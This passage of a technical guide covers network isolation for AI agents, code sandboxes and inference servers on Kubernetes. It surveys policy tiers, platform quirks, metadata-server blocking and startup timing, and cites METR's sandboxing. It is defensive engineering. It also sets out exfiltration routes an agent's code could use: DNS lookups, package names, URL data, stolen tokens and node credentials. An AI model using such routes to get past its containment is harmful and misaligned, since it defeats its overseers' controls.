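4. When a runtime opens a connection, the first packet has to pass the egress filter on its own node and then the ingress filter on the gateway's node. The nodes remember the connection and let its later packets and replies through.

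Plugins differ in where they decide whether to allow a connection. Kubernetes' *Admin Network Policy (ANP)* describes the reference implementation, which uses nftables, a packet filter in the Linux kernel, to intercept packets and pass them to an ordinary program on the node that decides whether to allow them. Cilium gives pods identity numbers based on their labels and keeps the permitted numbers in a table in the kernel, so it doesn't have to list every address. These tables can still fill up. *Cilium 1.20* (Vibert and Chaiehloudj, 2026) reports that a single rule for a broad group such as "the outside world" could add thousands of entries before that release reduced it to one.

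Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, translates selectors into address ranges. AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies* gives a limit of 24 combinations of port and protocol for each range, counted across all policies. A cluster with many narrow port rules could reach that limit.

The translation takes time. When Kubernetes replaces a gateway pod, the new pod has a new address, and for a few seconds an agent may be able to reach one gateway pod but not the other. Kubernetes provides no way to check whether every node is up to date with a policy. This is a nuisance for long-running services, but short-lived sandboxes need separate treatment for the moments around a pod's start.

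### What a NetworkPolicy does not cover

A pod with the setting `hostNetwork: true` runs on its node's network and shares the node's address. Programs that manage or monitor the node often run this way. Kubernetes does not define how network policies apply to such pods. Most plugins can't distinguish their traffic from the node's, so they ignore these pods when they match labels. With those plugins, a default deny in `agents` would not restrict a host-network pod in that namespace, and an ingress rule that names the pod's label would not admit its traffic. An administrator can match that traffic only by the node's address, which also matches every other host-network pod on the node.

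Every pod must also accept connections from its own node. An intruder who controls a host-network pod can therefore contact all the pods on the same node, whatever their policies. Red Hat encountered this exemption with SPIRE, software that issues workload identities and runs an agent on each node's host network. It advises recording each host-network pod as a known exception. On an agent platform, pods in the `agents`, `sandboxes` and `tools` namespaces usually don't need host networking, so any that use it are worth reviewing.

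Changing a policy may not close connections that are already open. Kubernetes allows plugins to close them or leave them open. If defenders notice an intruder sending data out through a tool server and add a stricter policy, the transfer may continue. Deleting the pod reliably ends the transfer but destroys any evidence in the pod's memory.

The filters also don't inspect the content of a request. A rule that allows port 8443 on the gateway permits both a harmless search and a request to delete a database if they use that port. NetworkPolicy covers only TCP, UDP and SCTP. Depending on the plugin, default deny may not stop ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`, which attackers have long used to smuggle out small amounts of data. The standard NetworkPolicy object also cannot log what it blocks.

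Partial support for network policies is harder to notice than a plugin that ignores them. A rule can use the `endPort` field to cover a range of ports, but a plugin that doesn't support the field applies the rule only to the first port. The gap could be more serious on EKS. AWS states that policies apply only to pods that belong to a Deployment, the usual Kubernetes object for running identical copies of a service, and that standalone pods with no recorded owner cannot have policies. If a tool server on EKS creates a standalone pod for each script, those sandboxes may have unrestricted network access even though their namespace has a default-deny policy that looks correct.

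### Rules for the whole cluster

NetworkPolicy gives cluster administrators no way to set a default for all namespaces. Each namespace needs its own default-deny policy, and a forgotten namespace stays open. Administrators also can't forbid a connection, because any team with permission to write policies in its namespace can add a rule that allows it. Kubernetes' *KEP-2091* (2021), a design proposal to fix this, traced the problem to NetworkPolicy's original purpose, which was to let developers protect their own applications. Those developers can leave out the connections they don't want.

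ClusterNetworkPolicy is the result. It applies to pods in any namespace that matches its selector, including namespaces that don't exist yet, and places its rules in one of two tiers around the ordinary policies. For each side of a connection, the plugin works through the tiers in order:

1. The Admin tier contains rules that teams cannot override.
2. The NetworkPolicy tier contains the ordinary policies described above.
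3. The Baseline tier contains defaults for pods that no NetworkPolicy selects in that direction.

If nothing in any tier settles the matter, the connection is allowed.

Each ClusterNetworkPolicy has a priority from 0 to 1,000. Within a tier, the plugin checks policies with lower numbers first, reads each policy's rules from top to bottom, and applies the action of the first rule that matches. Accept allows the traffic on that side and Deny blocks it, and after either action the plugin looks no further. Pass skips the remaining rules in the tier and leaves the decision to the next tier. If two policies in a tier share a priority and both match, the plugin may apply either. *NPEP-285*, the Kubernetes proposal that defined the object, notes that users cannot reliably predict which, so administrators should give every policy its own priority.

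Kubernetes' *API Object Overview* specifies that a ClusterNetworkPolicy does not isolate the pods it selects, so people used to NetworkPolicy can easily misread these rules. A policy whose only rule accepts calls from the gateway does not block any traffic.

An Admin rule that denies egress to 0.0.0.0/0 (every IPv4 address) to keep pods off the internet also blocks connections inside the cluster, because that range includes pod addresses. The Kubernetes project suggests placing a Pass rule for pod traffic before it. ClusterNetworkPolicy does not select host-network pods either.

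### One connection through three tiers

Suppose the example cluster's namespaces carry the zone labels described earlier, and its administrators have written two cluster-wide policies. The first keeps agents and sandboxes away from the tool servers:

```yaml
apiVersion: policy.networking.k8s.io/v1alpha2
kind: ClusterNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: tools-behind-gateway
spec:
  tier: Admin
  priority: 20
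  subject:
    namespaces:
      matchLabels: {zone: tools}
  ingress:
  - name: no-direct-calls
    action: Deny
    from:
    - namespaces:
        matchExpressions:
        - {key: zone, operator: In, values: [agents, sandboxes]}
```

The second is in the Baseline tier and denies incoming connections from all pods to all pods. A team now creates a namespace `tools-beta`, labelled `zone: tools`, and starts a tool server there on port 8080 without writing a NetworkPolicy. The gateway's own NetworkPolicy allows it to call that port in any namespace with this label. When the gateway tries, the two checks go as follows:

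| Tier | Egress check on the gateway pod | Ingress check on the new tool server |
|---|---|---|
| Admin | No rule applies, so continue | The Deny rule covers agents and sandboxes but not the gateway, so continue |
| NetworkPolicy | A rule matches: allowed | No policy selects the pod, so continue |
| Baseline | Not consulted | The Deny rule matches: blocked |

The connection fails, as it should until someone decides who may call the new server. Without the Baseline rule, the server would accept calls from any pod in the cluster except agents and sandboxes. To open the connection, the team adds a NetworkPolicy that admits the gateway. The NetworkPolicy tier now determines the result of the ingress check, and the plugin no longer evaluates Baseline for it. If the team also admits the agents by mistake, the Admin rule still blocks them.

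In the reference implementation, traffic moves on from the NetworkPolicy tier to Baseline only if no NetworkPolicy selects the pod. Kubernetes' *API Specification* for the older version of these objects gives the same condition. Google Cloud's *Configure cluster network policies* says that traffic moves on if it has no match in the NetworkPolicy tier, which presumably means the same thing. If "no match" meant that no rule matches, an ordinary default deny would stop working, because unlisted traffic would fall through to Baseline and perhaps to the final allow.

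Baseline rules can't guarantee that a connection stays blocked, because a team can override them completely with a NetworkPolicy that allows everything. Rules against connections that must never open, such as those from agents to tool servers, belong in the Admin tier.

### Does a global deny lock teams out?

A sweeping Deny rule in the Admin tier overrides every NetworkPolicy, so developers can no longer open the paths their applications need. An administrator would then have to approve every connection in the cluster by adding an Accept rule with a lower number. Red Hat says many teams assume that an administrator can achieve default deny with one such Deny rule, and calls this a dangerous misconception.

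Baseline was designed for this situation, and it resolves the objection, at least for default deny. In the `tools-beta` example, the team opened its own connection with an ordinary NetworkPolicy, without an administrator's help.

Pass is for cases where administrators want to set a firm limit without controlling every detail. They could write an Admin rule at priority 20 that passes calls to the tool servers from the gateway and the operations zone, and another at 30 that denies calls from all other pods. Teams would then decide which of their tool servers the gateway may call, but could not allow calls from the pods denied at 30. *Tiered Network Policy*, published by Tigera, the company behind Calico, argues that tiers without Pass would force administrators to track every connection between services at the top level. Tigera sells a product built on tiers, but the argument follows directly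 from how Deny works.

Pass also has a weakness, because traffic that an administrator passes is allowed if neither a NetworkPolicy nor a Baseline rule covers it. *Understanding network policy APIs*, Red Hat's manual for its own platform, therefore advises administrators who delegate with Pass to set a sensible minimum restriction in Baseline. The manual is rather more favourable to cluster-wide policies than the article is.

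The article's last objection is to relying on global policies alone, because they lack the detail that applications need and often break hidden cluster services and workloads that other programs create automatically. Google Cloud's sample policies show how this could happen. They include an Admin rule that lets all pods send lookups to the DNS server and a Baseline rule that denies incoming pod traffic in every namespace. The Admin rule covers only egress, and the Baseline rule also applies to the DNS server's pods. If both were applied as printed, they would seem to block lookups throughout the cluster, unless another policy allowed them into the DNS server's pods. An Admin rule that also allows lookups on ingress would prevent this.

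Red Hat's own solution generates a default-deny policy for each namespace from a template and lets developers add rules to it. This works well for namespaces that come from the template. Baseline covers the ones that someone creates by hand, so using both is better than using either alone. For the example cluster, this suggests a few Admin rules for the forbidden connections, a Baseline deny as a fallback, and ordinary NetworkPolicies for every approved connection in the connection table.

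### Status and support

ClusterNetworkPolicy has developed slowly. The 2021 proposal included two objects, AdminNetworkPolicy for firm rules and BaselineAdminNetworkPolicy for defaults, and scheduled the stable version for Kubernetes 1.27, which came out in 2023. Neither object got past the alpha stage. In October 2025, Kubernetes' *API update for v1alpha2* announced that the developers had merged them into ClusterNetworkPolicy, partly because clusters needed more than the one Baseline policy the old design allowed.

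The first release followed on 2 June 2026. Seetharaman (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released* set a beta target of around KubeCon North America, a conference held in November, but no beta appears to have followed by early December. The object therefore remains in alpha, which according to Kubernetes' *Versioning* means that its developers may still remove it or change it incompatibly. The June release already made incompatible changes. It renamed the action `Allow` to `Accept`, replaced `ports` with a new `protocols` field, and lowered the limit on rules from 100 to 25, so an administrator can't convert an old policy just by changing its title and tier.

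| Product | Support for ClusterNetworkPolicy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Calico | Replaces the older objects in version 3.32 | Migration before the upgrade |
| Kube-OVN | Yes, as of the June 2026 release | A version that includes it |
| Cilium | From version 1.20, July 2026 | A setting and a separate installation of the object type |
| GKE (Google) | Preview since August 2026 | Version 1.36.0-gke.4447000 and Dataplane V2 |
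| EKS (Amazon) | An Amazon version of the object since December 2025 | Kubernetes 1.29 and, on standard clusters, network plugin 1.21.1 |

Calico users face the most urgent change because version 3.32 no longer enforces AdminNetworkPolicy or BaselineAdminNetworkPolicy, according to Tigera's *What's New in Calico v3.32*. An administrator who upgrades before migrating loses the protection those policies gave. Kube-OVN's documentation may lag behind its code. Alauda's *Admin Network Policy*, a guide to a commercial platform that uses Kube-OVN, still describes the older objects. Red Hat's manual for OpenShift 4.18 does too. According to Red Hat, OpenShift's plugin, OVN-Kubernetes, enforces them in the same three-tier order.

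On Cilium, the feature is off until an administrator enables it. Cilium's *Network Policy* states that address ranges don't match pods or nodes by default, contrary to the standard. A Deny rule for 0.0.0.0/0 might therefore block pod traffic on one Cilium cluster but not on another, depending on the `policy-cidr-match-mode` option. Cilium's own policy types, which many of its users already have, belong to the middle tier even if they apply to the whole cluster, so an Admin rule overrides them.

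Google's version is the newest of the five. *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google worked on it with the Kubernetes and Cilium communities. It uses the standard API group, the prefix that identifies where an object type comes from, so a policy written for GKE should work on other clusters with little change. Google's guide still gives the older limit of 100 rules, so policies meant for several platforms should stay within 25.

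The examples in AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network policy capabilities* use Amazon's own API group, `networking.k8s.aws`. Administrators must at least change the API group to move a policy to or from EKS, and they should also check that the policy behaves the same way. The AWS guide describes Deny rules in the Admin tier as taking effect before Allow rules, whereas the standard applies rules strictly by priority and position. If a policy first accepts one monitoring pod from another team's namespace and then denies that whole namespace, the monitoring pod gets in under the standard but not under AWS's description.

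The guide also lists a default deny as the last tier, although it opens by saying that pods have no restrictions by default. These statements can't both be true for a pod that no policy covers. An administrator on EKS can test this by creating such a pod and trying to connect to it. Until then, they should write the Baseline deny explicitly.

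## Restricting agent runtimes and code sandboxes

The simplest way to let an agent run code is to start the code in the same pod as the agent runtime, as another process or a second container. All containers in a pod share one network address, so no network policy can distinguish the code from the runtime. If the invoice agent's runtime may call the gateway, the script that counts errors may call it too. If the script can also read the runtime's gateway token, it can request any tool call the agent may make, without involving the model.

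The agent runtime needs a route to the model, but a script that counts lines in a log needs no network at all. Running them in separate pods in separate zones lets an administrator block all network access for the script without cutting the runtime off from the model.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, divides its evaluation system, Hawk, in this way. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the process that runs the agent loop makes every model call with a short-lived token, while the sandbox has neither a model key nor the gateway's address. However, METR trusts the loop and leaves its outgoing connections open, partly so that it can install packages. Podala Narasimha distrusts the agent process as well as the sandbox. This stricter assumption is easy to adopt in the example cluster, where a runtime needs only two destinations.

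### Policies for the two namespaces

In `agents`, this policy replaces `runtime-to-gateway` and works alongside the default deny:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-runtime
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: agent-runtime}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway}
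      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: gateway}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8080}
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: operations}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: monitoring}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 9090}
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway}
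      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: gateway}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8443}
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
```

The ingress rules let the gateway deliver tasks and let the monitoring pods collect metrics. The last rule works only if the DNS server runs in `kube-system`, as it does on most clusters.

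The sandbox policy is shorter:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: sandbox
  namespace: sandboxes
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: tools}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: sandbox-manager}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8888}
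```

The sandbox network policy lists `Egress` under `policyTypes` but contains no egress rules, so sandboxes can't open any connection. The tool server that manages them, labelled `sandbox-manager`, gets a sandbox's address from the API server and connects to the sandbox. The script's output returns over the same connection.

Blocking DNS prevents scripts from leaking data through lookups. A script could look up a name such as `acct-4471.attacker.example`. The cluster's DNS server would forward the lookup to a server run by the attacker, who would receive the account number without any direct connection from the script. Agents need DNS to find the gateway, so they can still leak data this way unless the DNS server refuses outside names. METR's sandboxes can also use the cluster's DNS server by default, and a task has to set `network_mode: none` to prevent it.

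Neither policy allows traffic between pods in its own namespace, so agents can't connect to other agents, and sandboxes can't connect to other sandboxes. Administrators sometimes add rules for `podSelector: {}`, which matches every pod in the namespace, to simplify setup. Adding these rules to both ingress and egress in `sandboxes` would let one user's script attack another's.

A sandbox can do without its one ingress rule if commands reach it through the API server. METR's trusted process starts commands and copies files this way. The API server passes them to the container through the node, so network policies don't affect this traffic. With this method, the tool server would need permission to run commands in pods, which Podala Narasimha withholds from agents because it leads directly to greater privileges. The permission should cover only the `sandboxes` namespace.

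### The cloud metadata address

A virtual machine on any of the main clouds can fetch information about itself from a metadata server at 169.254.169.254. This information may include temporary credentials for the cloud account the machine runs under. *Limit metadata server access to specific Windows users or processes* (Passing, 2021) notes that on Google Cloud even a process running as the low-privilege user `nobody` can obtain these credentials by default. Pods send their traffic through the node, so they can often obtain the node's credentials too unless something blocks them. An attacker can usually use stolen credentials from outside the cluster, where the cluster's network policies have no effect.

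The two policies above already block the address because they don't list it. The risk comes from later additions. An administrator who gives some pods internet access might allow 0.0.0.0/0, which includes the metadata address. Taylor (2025), in *Blocking Instance Metadata Service Access from Kubernetes Pods*, recommends carving it out of such rules, which NetworkPolicy supports with `except`:

```yaml
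  egress:
  - to:
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 0.0.0.0/0
        except: [169.254.169.254/32]
```

The exception only narrows its own rule. If another policy allows the whole range without it, the address is open again. A Deny rule in the Admin tier remains in force whatever teams add:

```yaml
apiVersion: policy.networking.k8s.io/v1alpha2
kind: ClusterNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: no-node-credentials
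spec:
  tier: Admin
  priority: 10
  subject:
    namespaces:
      matchExpressions:
      - {key: zone, operator: In, values: [agents, sandboxes]}
  egress:
  - name: metadata
    action: Deny
    to:
    - networks: [169.254.169.254/32, 169.254.170.23/32]
```

The second address belongs to EKS Pod Identity, Amazon's service for giving individual pods cloud credentials. METR blocks both addresses for every sandbox. The rule doesn't apply to tool servers, because some of them get their own cloud credentials this way.

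Each cloud also has settings that reduce the danger if the network rule fails:

| Cloud | What a pod might obtain | Additional protection |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Credentials for the node's role | Require version 2 of the metadata service with a hop limit of 1, so that its replies don't travel past the node to a pod |
| Google Cloud | Tokens for the node's service account, and the node's setup data | Workload Identity Federation for GKE, which gives a pod tokens for its own account instead |
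| Azure | Tokens for the node's managed identity | The AKS option that restricts pods' access to the metadata service, and a block on 168.63.129.16, which also serves node configuration |

On GKE, the metadata server that pods contact runs on each node, and Kubernetes exempts traffic between a pod and its own node from network policies. An administrator should therefore test that pods can't reach the server instead of assuming that the block works. Taylor does this by requesting `http://169.254.169.254/` from inside a pod, which should time out. *Escaping GKE gVisor sandboxing using metadata*, by the hosting company Koyeb, describes a configuration in which pods in GKE's gVisor sandbox could reach the metadata server, although they are not supposed to. Koyeb found this configuration while testing network policies.

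### The Agent Sandbox project

Many platforms will create their sandboxes with Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes project for agent workspaces. Agent Sandbox's *Overview* describes four types of object:

- A Sandbox is a single pod with a stable name and, optionally, storage that survives restarts.
- A SandboxTemplate holds settings that many sandboxes share.
- A SandboxWarmPool keeps unassigned sandboxes running.
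- A SandboxClaim is a request for one sandbox from a pool.

In the example cluster, the tool server creates a claim, and the project's controller assigns it a sandbox that is already running.

The current Agent Sandbox API version is `v1beta1`, but Podala Narasimha's sample sandbox and Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE* still use `v1alpha1`. Changing the version number is not always enough to update these files. For example, a claim in Google's guide names a template, but Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API* requires a claim to name a warm pool.

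Unless told otherwise, the controller creates a NetworkPolicy for each template. The template's settings determine what it allows:

| Setting in the template | Incoming connections | Outgoing connections |
|---|---|---|
| `networkPolicy` left out | Only from the Sandbox Router, the project's own proxy | Public internet, but no private addresses or metadata server |
| `networkPolicy` with rules | Those listed | Those listed, or none if `egress` is empty |
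| `networkPolicyManagement: Unmanaged` | Whatever other policies allow | Whatever other policies allow |

The default in the first row defeats the `sandbox` policy above. Because NetworkPolicies add up, the controller's policy gives every sandbox internet access even if the namespace has a default deny. A hostile script in the invoice example could then upload the export logs. To prevent this, the template needs an explicit policy:

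```yaml
  networkPolicy:
    ingress:
    - from:
      - namespaceSelector:
          matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: tools}
        podSelector:
          matchLabels: {app: sandbox-manager}
      ports:
      - {protocol: TCP, port: 8888}
```

An administrator who wants to keep all policies in one place can set `Unmanaged` and rely on the namespace's policy. The namespace's policy also suits sandboxes created directly, without a template. Agent Sandbox's *Composing Sandbox with Network Policies* calls the Sandbox object a low-level primitive and leaves users to add a policy.

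All sandboxes from a template share one network policy, so an edit to the template's network rules also applies to sandboxes that are already running. Changes to other pod settings don't affect existing pods. For example, if an administrator adds gVisor to a template, a warm pool with the default update strategy may keep handing out old pods without it. The `Recreate` strategy replaces unclaimed pods, but sandboxes already in use keep their old settings.

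Google manages and upgrades the controller in its GKE version. Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* states that sandboxes may reach the public internet by default and that the blocked destinations are private address ranges, the cluster's DNS server and 169.254.0.0/16. Google Cloud's *Agent Sandbox* describes the network posture as "Default Deny", which a reader could easily take to mean no internet access.

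GKE and other clusters differ mainly in admission, the check the API server makes before it accepts an object. GKE automatically rejects sandboxes that lack gVisor, use the host network or mount the node's files. Customers can't change these rules, but they can change or delete a second set, which includes a ban on running as root. On other clusters, administrators have to install such checks themselves.

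### The first seconds of a pod

Network policies that take effect a few seconds late rarely harm a long-running service, but a ten-second script might finish before they take effect, and it needs only one request to fetch credentials from the metadata server.

Suppose the tool server creates a new sandbox and a new policy for it at the same moment:

1. The API server stores both objects. The scheduler picks a node, and the kubelet begins to start the pod.

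2. Meanwhile the network plugin learns of the policy and starts to turn it into packet filters.

3. If the pod starts first, it may run without protection until the plugin catches up. Kubernetes permits this even for plugins that fully follow its rules.

If the policy has existed for some time, a conforming plugin must restrict the pod before its first container starts. The plugin may add the allow rules later, so the pod might briefly have no network access, which is safe.

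Operators should therefore apply a permanent policy to the whole `sandboxes` namespace well before any script runs, and use per-session policies only to add access. Hawk works roughly this way, applying its rules for each test run on top of a permanent cluster-wide policy that selects every pod in a sandbox namespace and denies outgoing connections by default.

In Amazon's VPC plugin, the default on EKS, the `NETWORK_POLICY_ENFORCING_MODE` setting controls whether new pods start with open network access. In `standard` mode, the default, a new pod has open access until the plugin has applied its policies. In `strict` mode, the pod starts with network access blocked. Strict mode applies to every pod on the pod network, so each one, including the DNS server, needs policies allowing all the connections it needs. This is much easier in a cluster used only for sandboxes.

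AWS limits network policies to pods that belong to a Deployment, but the recorded owner of a pod made by Agent Sandbox is a Sandbox or a warm pool. EKS administrators therefore also need to check that the policies apply to sandboxes at all.

Kubernetes introduced warm pools to save time, but they also largely avoid the problem at startup by giving the plugin time to apply its filters before a script arrives. A claim that includes its own environment variables or storage loses this benefit, because the controller then starts a new pod. In new pods, an init container, which runs before the main program, could keep trying a forbidden address and exit only when the connection fails. That would show that the filter for that address is in place before untrusted code runs.

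### Session labels and identity limits

Platforms often label each sandbox with a session number so that operators can find it. This can overload Cilium with identities, because it gives every distinct set of relevant labels its own identity number.

Agent Sandbox's *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* demonstrates these identities using two sandboxes with different service accounts and labels. A policy allowed access to GitHub for the first sandbox's label, and only that sandbox could download code from there. The service accounts did not affect the result because the Cilium policy matched the labels.

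Cilium stores a pod's identity in 16 bits and reserves the values below 256, which leaves 65,280 for the pods of one cluster. It also keeps an unused identity for a while, by default about 30 minutes. The number in use is roughly:

identities = new sessions per second × seconds that each identity lasts

If sessions last 10 minutes, each identity lasts about 40 minutes. The cluster would run out of identities at about 27 new sessions per second (65,280 identities ÷ 2,400 seconds), or about 98,000 an hour. Few platforms start that many, although large evaluation or training runs might.

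Cilium could first reach a different limit, the size of the table of permitted identities it keeps for each pod. The default has long been 16,384 entries. The tool server's egress rule for sandboxes uses one entry per sandbox identity, so about seven new sessions per second would fill the tool server's table. It might then be unable to reach some new sandboxes.

Administrators can configure Cilium to ignore the session label when it assigns identities, so that all sandboxes with otherwise identical labels share one identity. This works for the example cluster because its policies treat every sandbox alike. Hawk has to include a label for each test run in the identity, because a run may contain several pods that must reach each other but not the pods of other runs.

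Session numbers can also go in annotations, which selectors don't match. A platform that lets callers choose labels should limit which ones they can set. Agent Sandbox accepts a label from a claim only if the label's key begins with an approved domain, `sandbox.users.io` by default, so a claim can't label its sandbox `zone: tools`.

### gVisor, Kata Containers and missing tokens

A script that exploits the node's kernel can escape its sandbox, act as the node and use the node's network, where pod network policies don't apply. gVisor and Kata Containers make this harder because an attacker must first break gVisor's software kernel or escape Kata's virtual machine. Removing the pod's service account token addresses a separate risk, that code in the sandbox will use the pod's identity to access the API server.

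None of these measures can replace the others:

| Attempt by a script in a sandbox | Network policy | gVisor or Kata | No service account token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an internal database that has no password | Blocks it | No effect | No effect |
| Attack the node's kernel | No effect | Adds a barrier | No effect |
| Call the API server with the pod's token | Blocks the call | No effect | Leaves no token to use |
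| Print the token so that someone can use it elsewhere | No effect | No effect | Leaves no token to print |
| Fetch the node's cloud credentials | Blocks it | Usually no effect | No effect |

Stronger isolation reduces speed somewhat. According to Podala Narasimha, gVisor slows programs that make many system calls, such as those that handle many small files. The choice also depends on the cloud provider. GKE offers gVisor as a managed feature and AKS offers Kata, while EKS customers have to install and patch either one themselves.

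Kubernetes has no cluster-wide default for this kind of isolation, so each pod has to specify its runtime. METR warns that services defined by its tasks run as ordinary containers at Hawk's `standard` isolation level unless someone chooses a stronger runtime. Similarly, Agent Sandbox turns off the automatic token for sandboxes created from a template, unless the template specifies otherwise, but not for those created directly.

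An admission rule can catch both omissions. The one in Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* requires gVisor and forbids host networking. It turns off the automatic token and rejects projected volumes that contain tokens, which would otherwise let someone add a token by hand. In the project's tests, the API server rejected all 17 faulty sandboxes. The rule checks only Sandbox objects, so it wouldn't stop someone from creating an ordinary pod in the same namespace. Only the service account of the project's controller should have permission to create pods there.

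### When an agent needs packages

Code written by a model often imports a library that the sandbox lacks. Installing the library normally requires a connection to a public package index such as PyPI, which the sandbox policy blocks.

The safest solution is to build the libraries into the sandbox's image. rig-research's *Default-deny egress on GKE Dataplane V2* (2026) recommends this for agents and blocks the npm package index at the network level. The pod needs no egress rule to get the libraries this way because the node downloads the image, and the pod's policies don't cover the node's traffic. Prebuilt images also suit warm pools. However, someone has to predict which libraries scripts will need and rebuild the image when one is missing. For data analysis, a few dozen popular libraries probably cover most requests.

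If the requests vary too much, the organisation can run a mirror, an internal server with copies of approved packages. The sandboxes then need one egress rule for the mirror, and either a fixed address for it or access to DNS. If a separate process copies packages into the mirror and the mirror opens no connections, the sandboxes' reach grows from zero zones to one. If the mirror fetches packages from the internet on request, the internet is two steps from the sandboxes, and an attacker may be able to smuggle data out in the names of requested packages.

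Temporary access means opening a route to the package index during installation and closing it before the script runs. This takes the least preparation but is the hardest to do safely. With Agent Sandbox, changing a template's network rules would open the route for every sandbox that uses the template. Closing the route may leave existing connections open, depending on the network plugin. Changing a single sandbox is easier in some systems, such as NVIDIA's OpenShell, which can change a sandbox's network rules while the sandbox is running.

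Using two sandboxes is cleaner on an ordinary cluster. The first has access to the package index and installs the libraries on a storage volume, but receives none of the user's data. The second has no network access and runs the script with that volume attached. The package index's operator can still see which libraries the task needs, but a malicious installer has no user data to steal.

Limiting the sandbox to a few approved websites gives only partial protection. METR points out that an agent can still send data to an approved host, for instance by uploading it to a package index. In `strict` mode, Hawk's proxy normally allows only requests that read data and limits their bodies to one byte, but a script can still put data in a URL or a header. Podala Narasimha would route any internet traffic from the sandbox through an inspecting proxy and require a person's approval. Approval is reasonable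 for an occasional unusual package, but people who must approve dozens of installations a day are unlikely to check them carefully.

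## Restricting inference servers and the traffic between GPU nodes

An inference server runs software that the organisation chose, so it is less likely than a sandbox to attack other pods. The greater risk is that other pods attack it. Clients send model requests to one port, 8000 in the example cluster. The server also has internal ports, which the processes and machines that share a model use to exchange data. On several widely used servers, some of these internal ports accept messages from anything that can connect.

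### Why a server has internal ports

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 140 GB, and many data-centre GPUs have only 80 GB of memory. The server therefore splits the model across several GPUs, which have to exchange data to produce each token (a word or part of a word).

Tensor parallelism gives each GPU a slice of every layer. The cloud provider Hyperstack explains that all the GPUs work on the same request and synchronise at each layer. A model with 80 layers that synchronises twice per layer needs 160 exchanges per token. These add 1.6 milliseconds to every token if each exchange takes 10 microseconds, or 16 milliseconds if each takes 100 microseconds.

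Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU or machine a block of consecutive layers, so data passes between them only at block boundaries. Red Hat's *Distributed inference with vLLM* (2025) recommends tensor parallelism within nodes and pipeline parallelism between them, unless the links between nodes are fast.

Internal traffic also comes from the KV cache. As a model reads a prompt, its attention layers compute numbers called keys and values for each token. The model needs them again for every token it writes, so the server stores them in this cache. Reading the prompt (prefill) and writing the answer (decode) strain a GPU differently, so large deployments often use separate servers for them and must send the cache from the prefill server to the decode server. A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, each with 8 pairs of key and value vectors per token. Each vector holds 128 numbers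 of 2 bytes each, so one token takes up 80 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A prompt of 10,000 tokens produces 3.3 GB, which takes 2.6 seconds to send at 10 Gbit/s and less than a tenth of a second at 400 Gbit/s.

These speeds explain why developers left checks and encryption out of internal traffic, and why operators buy special networks for it. A model that fits on one node can avoid most of the problem. Single nodes are easier to secure because the GPUs exchange data inside one pod, and Red Hat's *Single Node, Multi-GPU vs Multi-Node, Multi-GPU vLLM* recommends them for performance. The 140 GB model fits comfortably on a node with eight 80 GB GPUs.

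### vLLM's guidance on internal traffic

The October 2026 version of vLLM's *Security* guide still describes all communication between nodes as insecure by default and requires an isolated network for it. Much of the traffic runs over PyTorch Distributed, a library that sends messages unencrypted, has no authorisation and accepts connections from anywhere. Even a vLLM server on a single machine uses it. One of the library's services listens on every network address by default. PyTorch's developers regard this as intended, so administrators can't expect a patch to make these ports safe to expose.

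A typical vLLM deployment may use the following ports:

| Port | Purpose | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 8000 | Requests to the model | The gateway |
| 14579 | KV cache transfer | Pods that share the model |
| 29500 | Coordination between copies of the model that divide up the requests | Pods that share the model |
| 5600 and up | Handshake before a KV cache transfer with NIXL, a transfer library | Prefill and decode servers |
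| Assigned at random | Messages between the server's own processes | Pods that share the model |
| Chosen by the operator | Optional gRPC interface | Usually nobody |

The gRPC interface is off unless an operator chooses a port for it. It has no authentication, and a caller can use it to run the model, pause it or, in some configurations, shut it down. Multi-node servers often use Ray, a framework for running Python programs across many machines, which opens more ports.

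vLLM's *NixlConnector Usage Guide* gives each server on a machine its own handshake port, counting up from 5600. The decode server normally reads the cache from the prefill server, but in an optional mode for long conversations the prefill server also reads from the decode server. Policies should then allow connections in both directions.

### Servers that trusted any sender

In 2025, security researchers found that several inference servers would run code sent to their internal ports. The cause was usually pickle, Python's built-in format for turning objects into bytes. A pickled message can contain instructions that run when the recipient unpacks it, so a program that unpacks messages from untrusted senders lets them run code on its machine.

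Oligo Security, which found many of these flaws, traced them to copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a competitor of vLLM, began with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM. Oligo also found thousands of sockets of the affected type open to the public internet, some clearly on production inference servers.

| Reported | Project | Affected part | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Meta's Llama Stack | Internal messages | Patched |
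| 2025 | vLLM | KV cache transfer with Mooncake | 0.8.0 for one flaw, 0.8.5 for another |
| 2025 | vLLM | KV cache transfer with PyNcclPipe | 0.8.5 |
| May 2025 | vLLM | Multi-node messages in the old V0 engine | No patch; gone in 0.10.0 |
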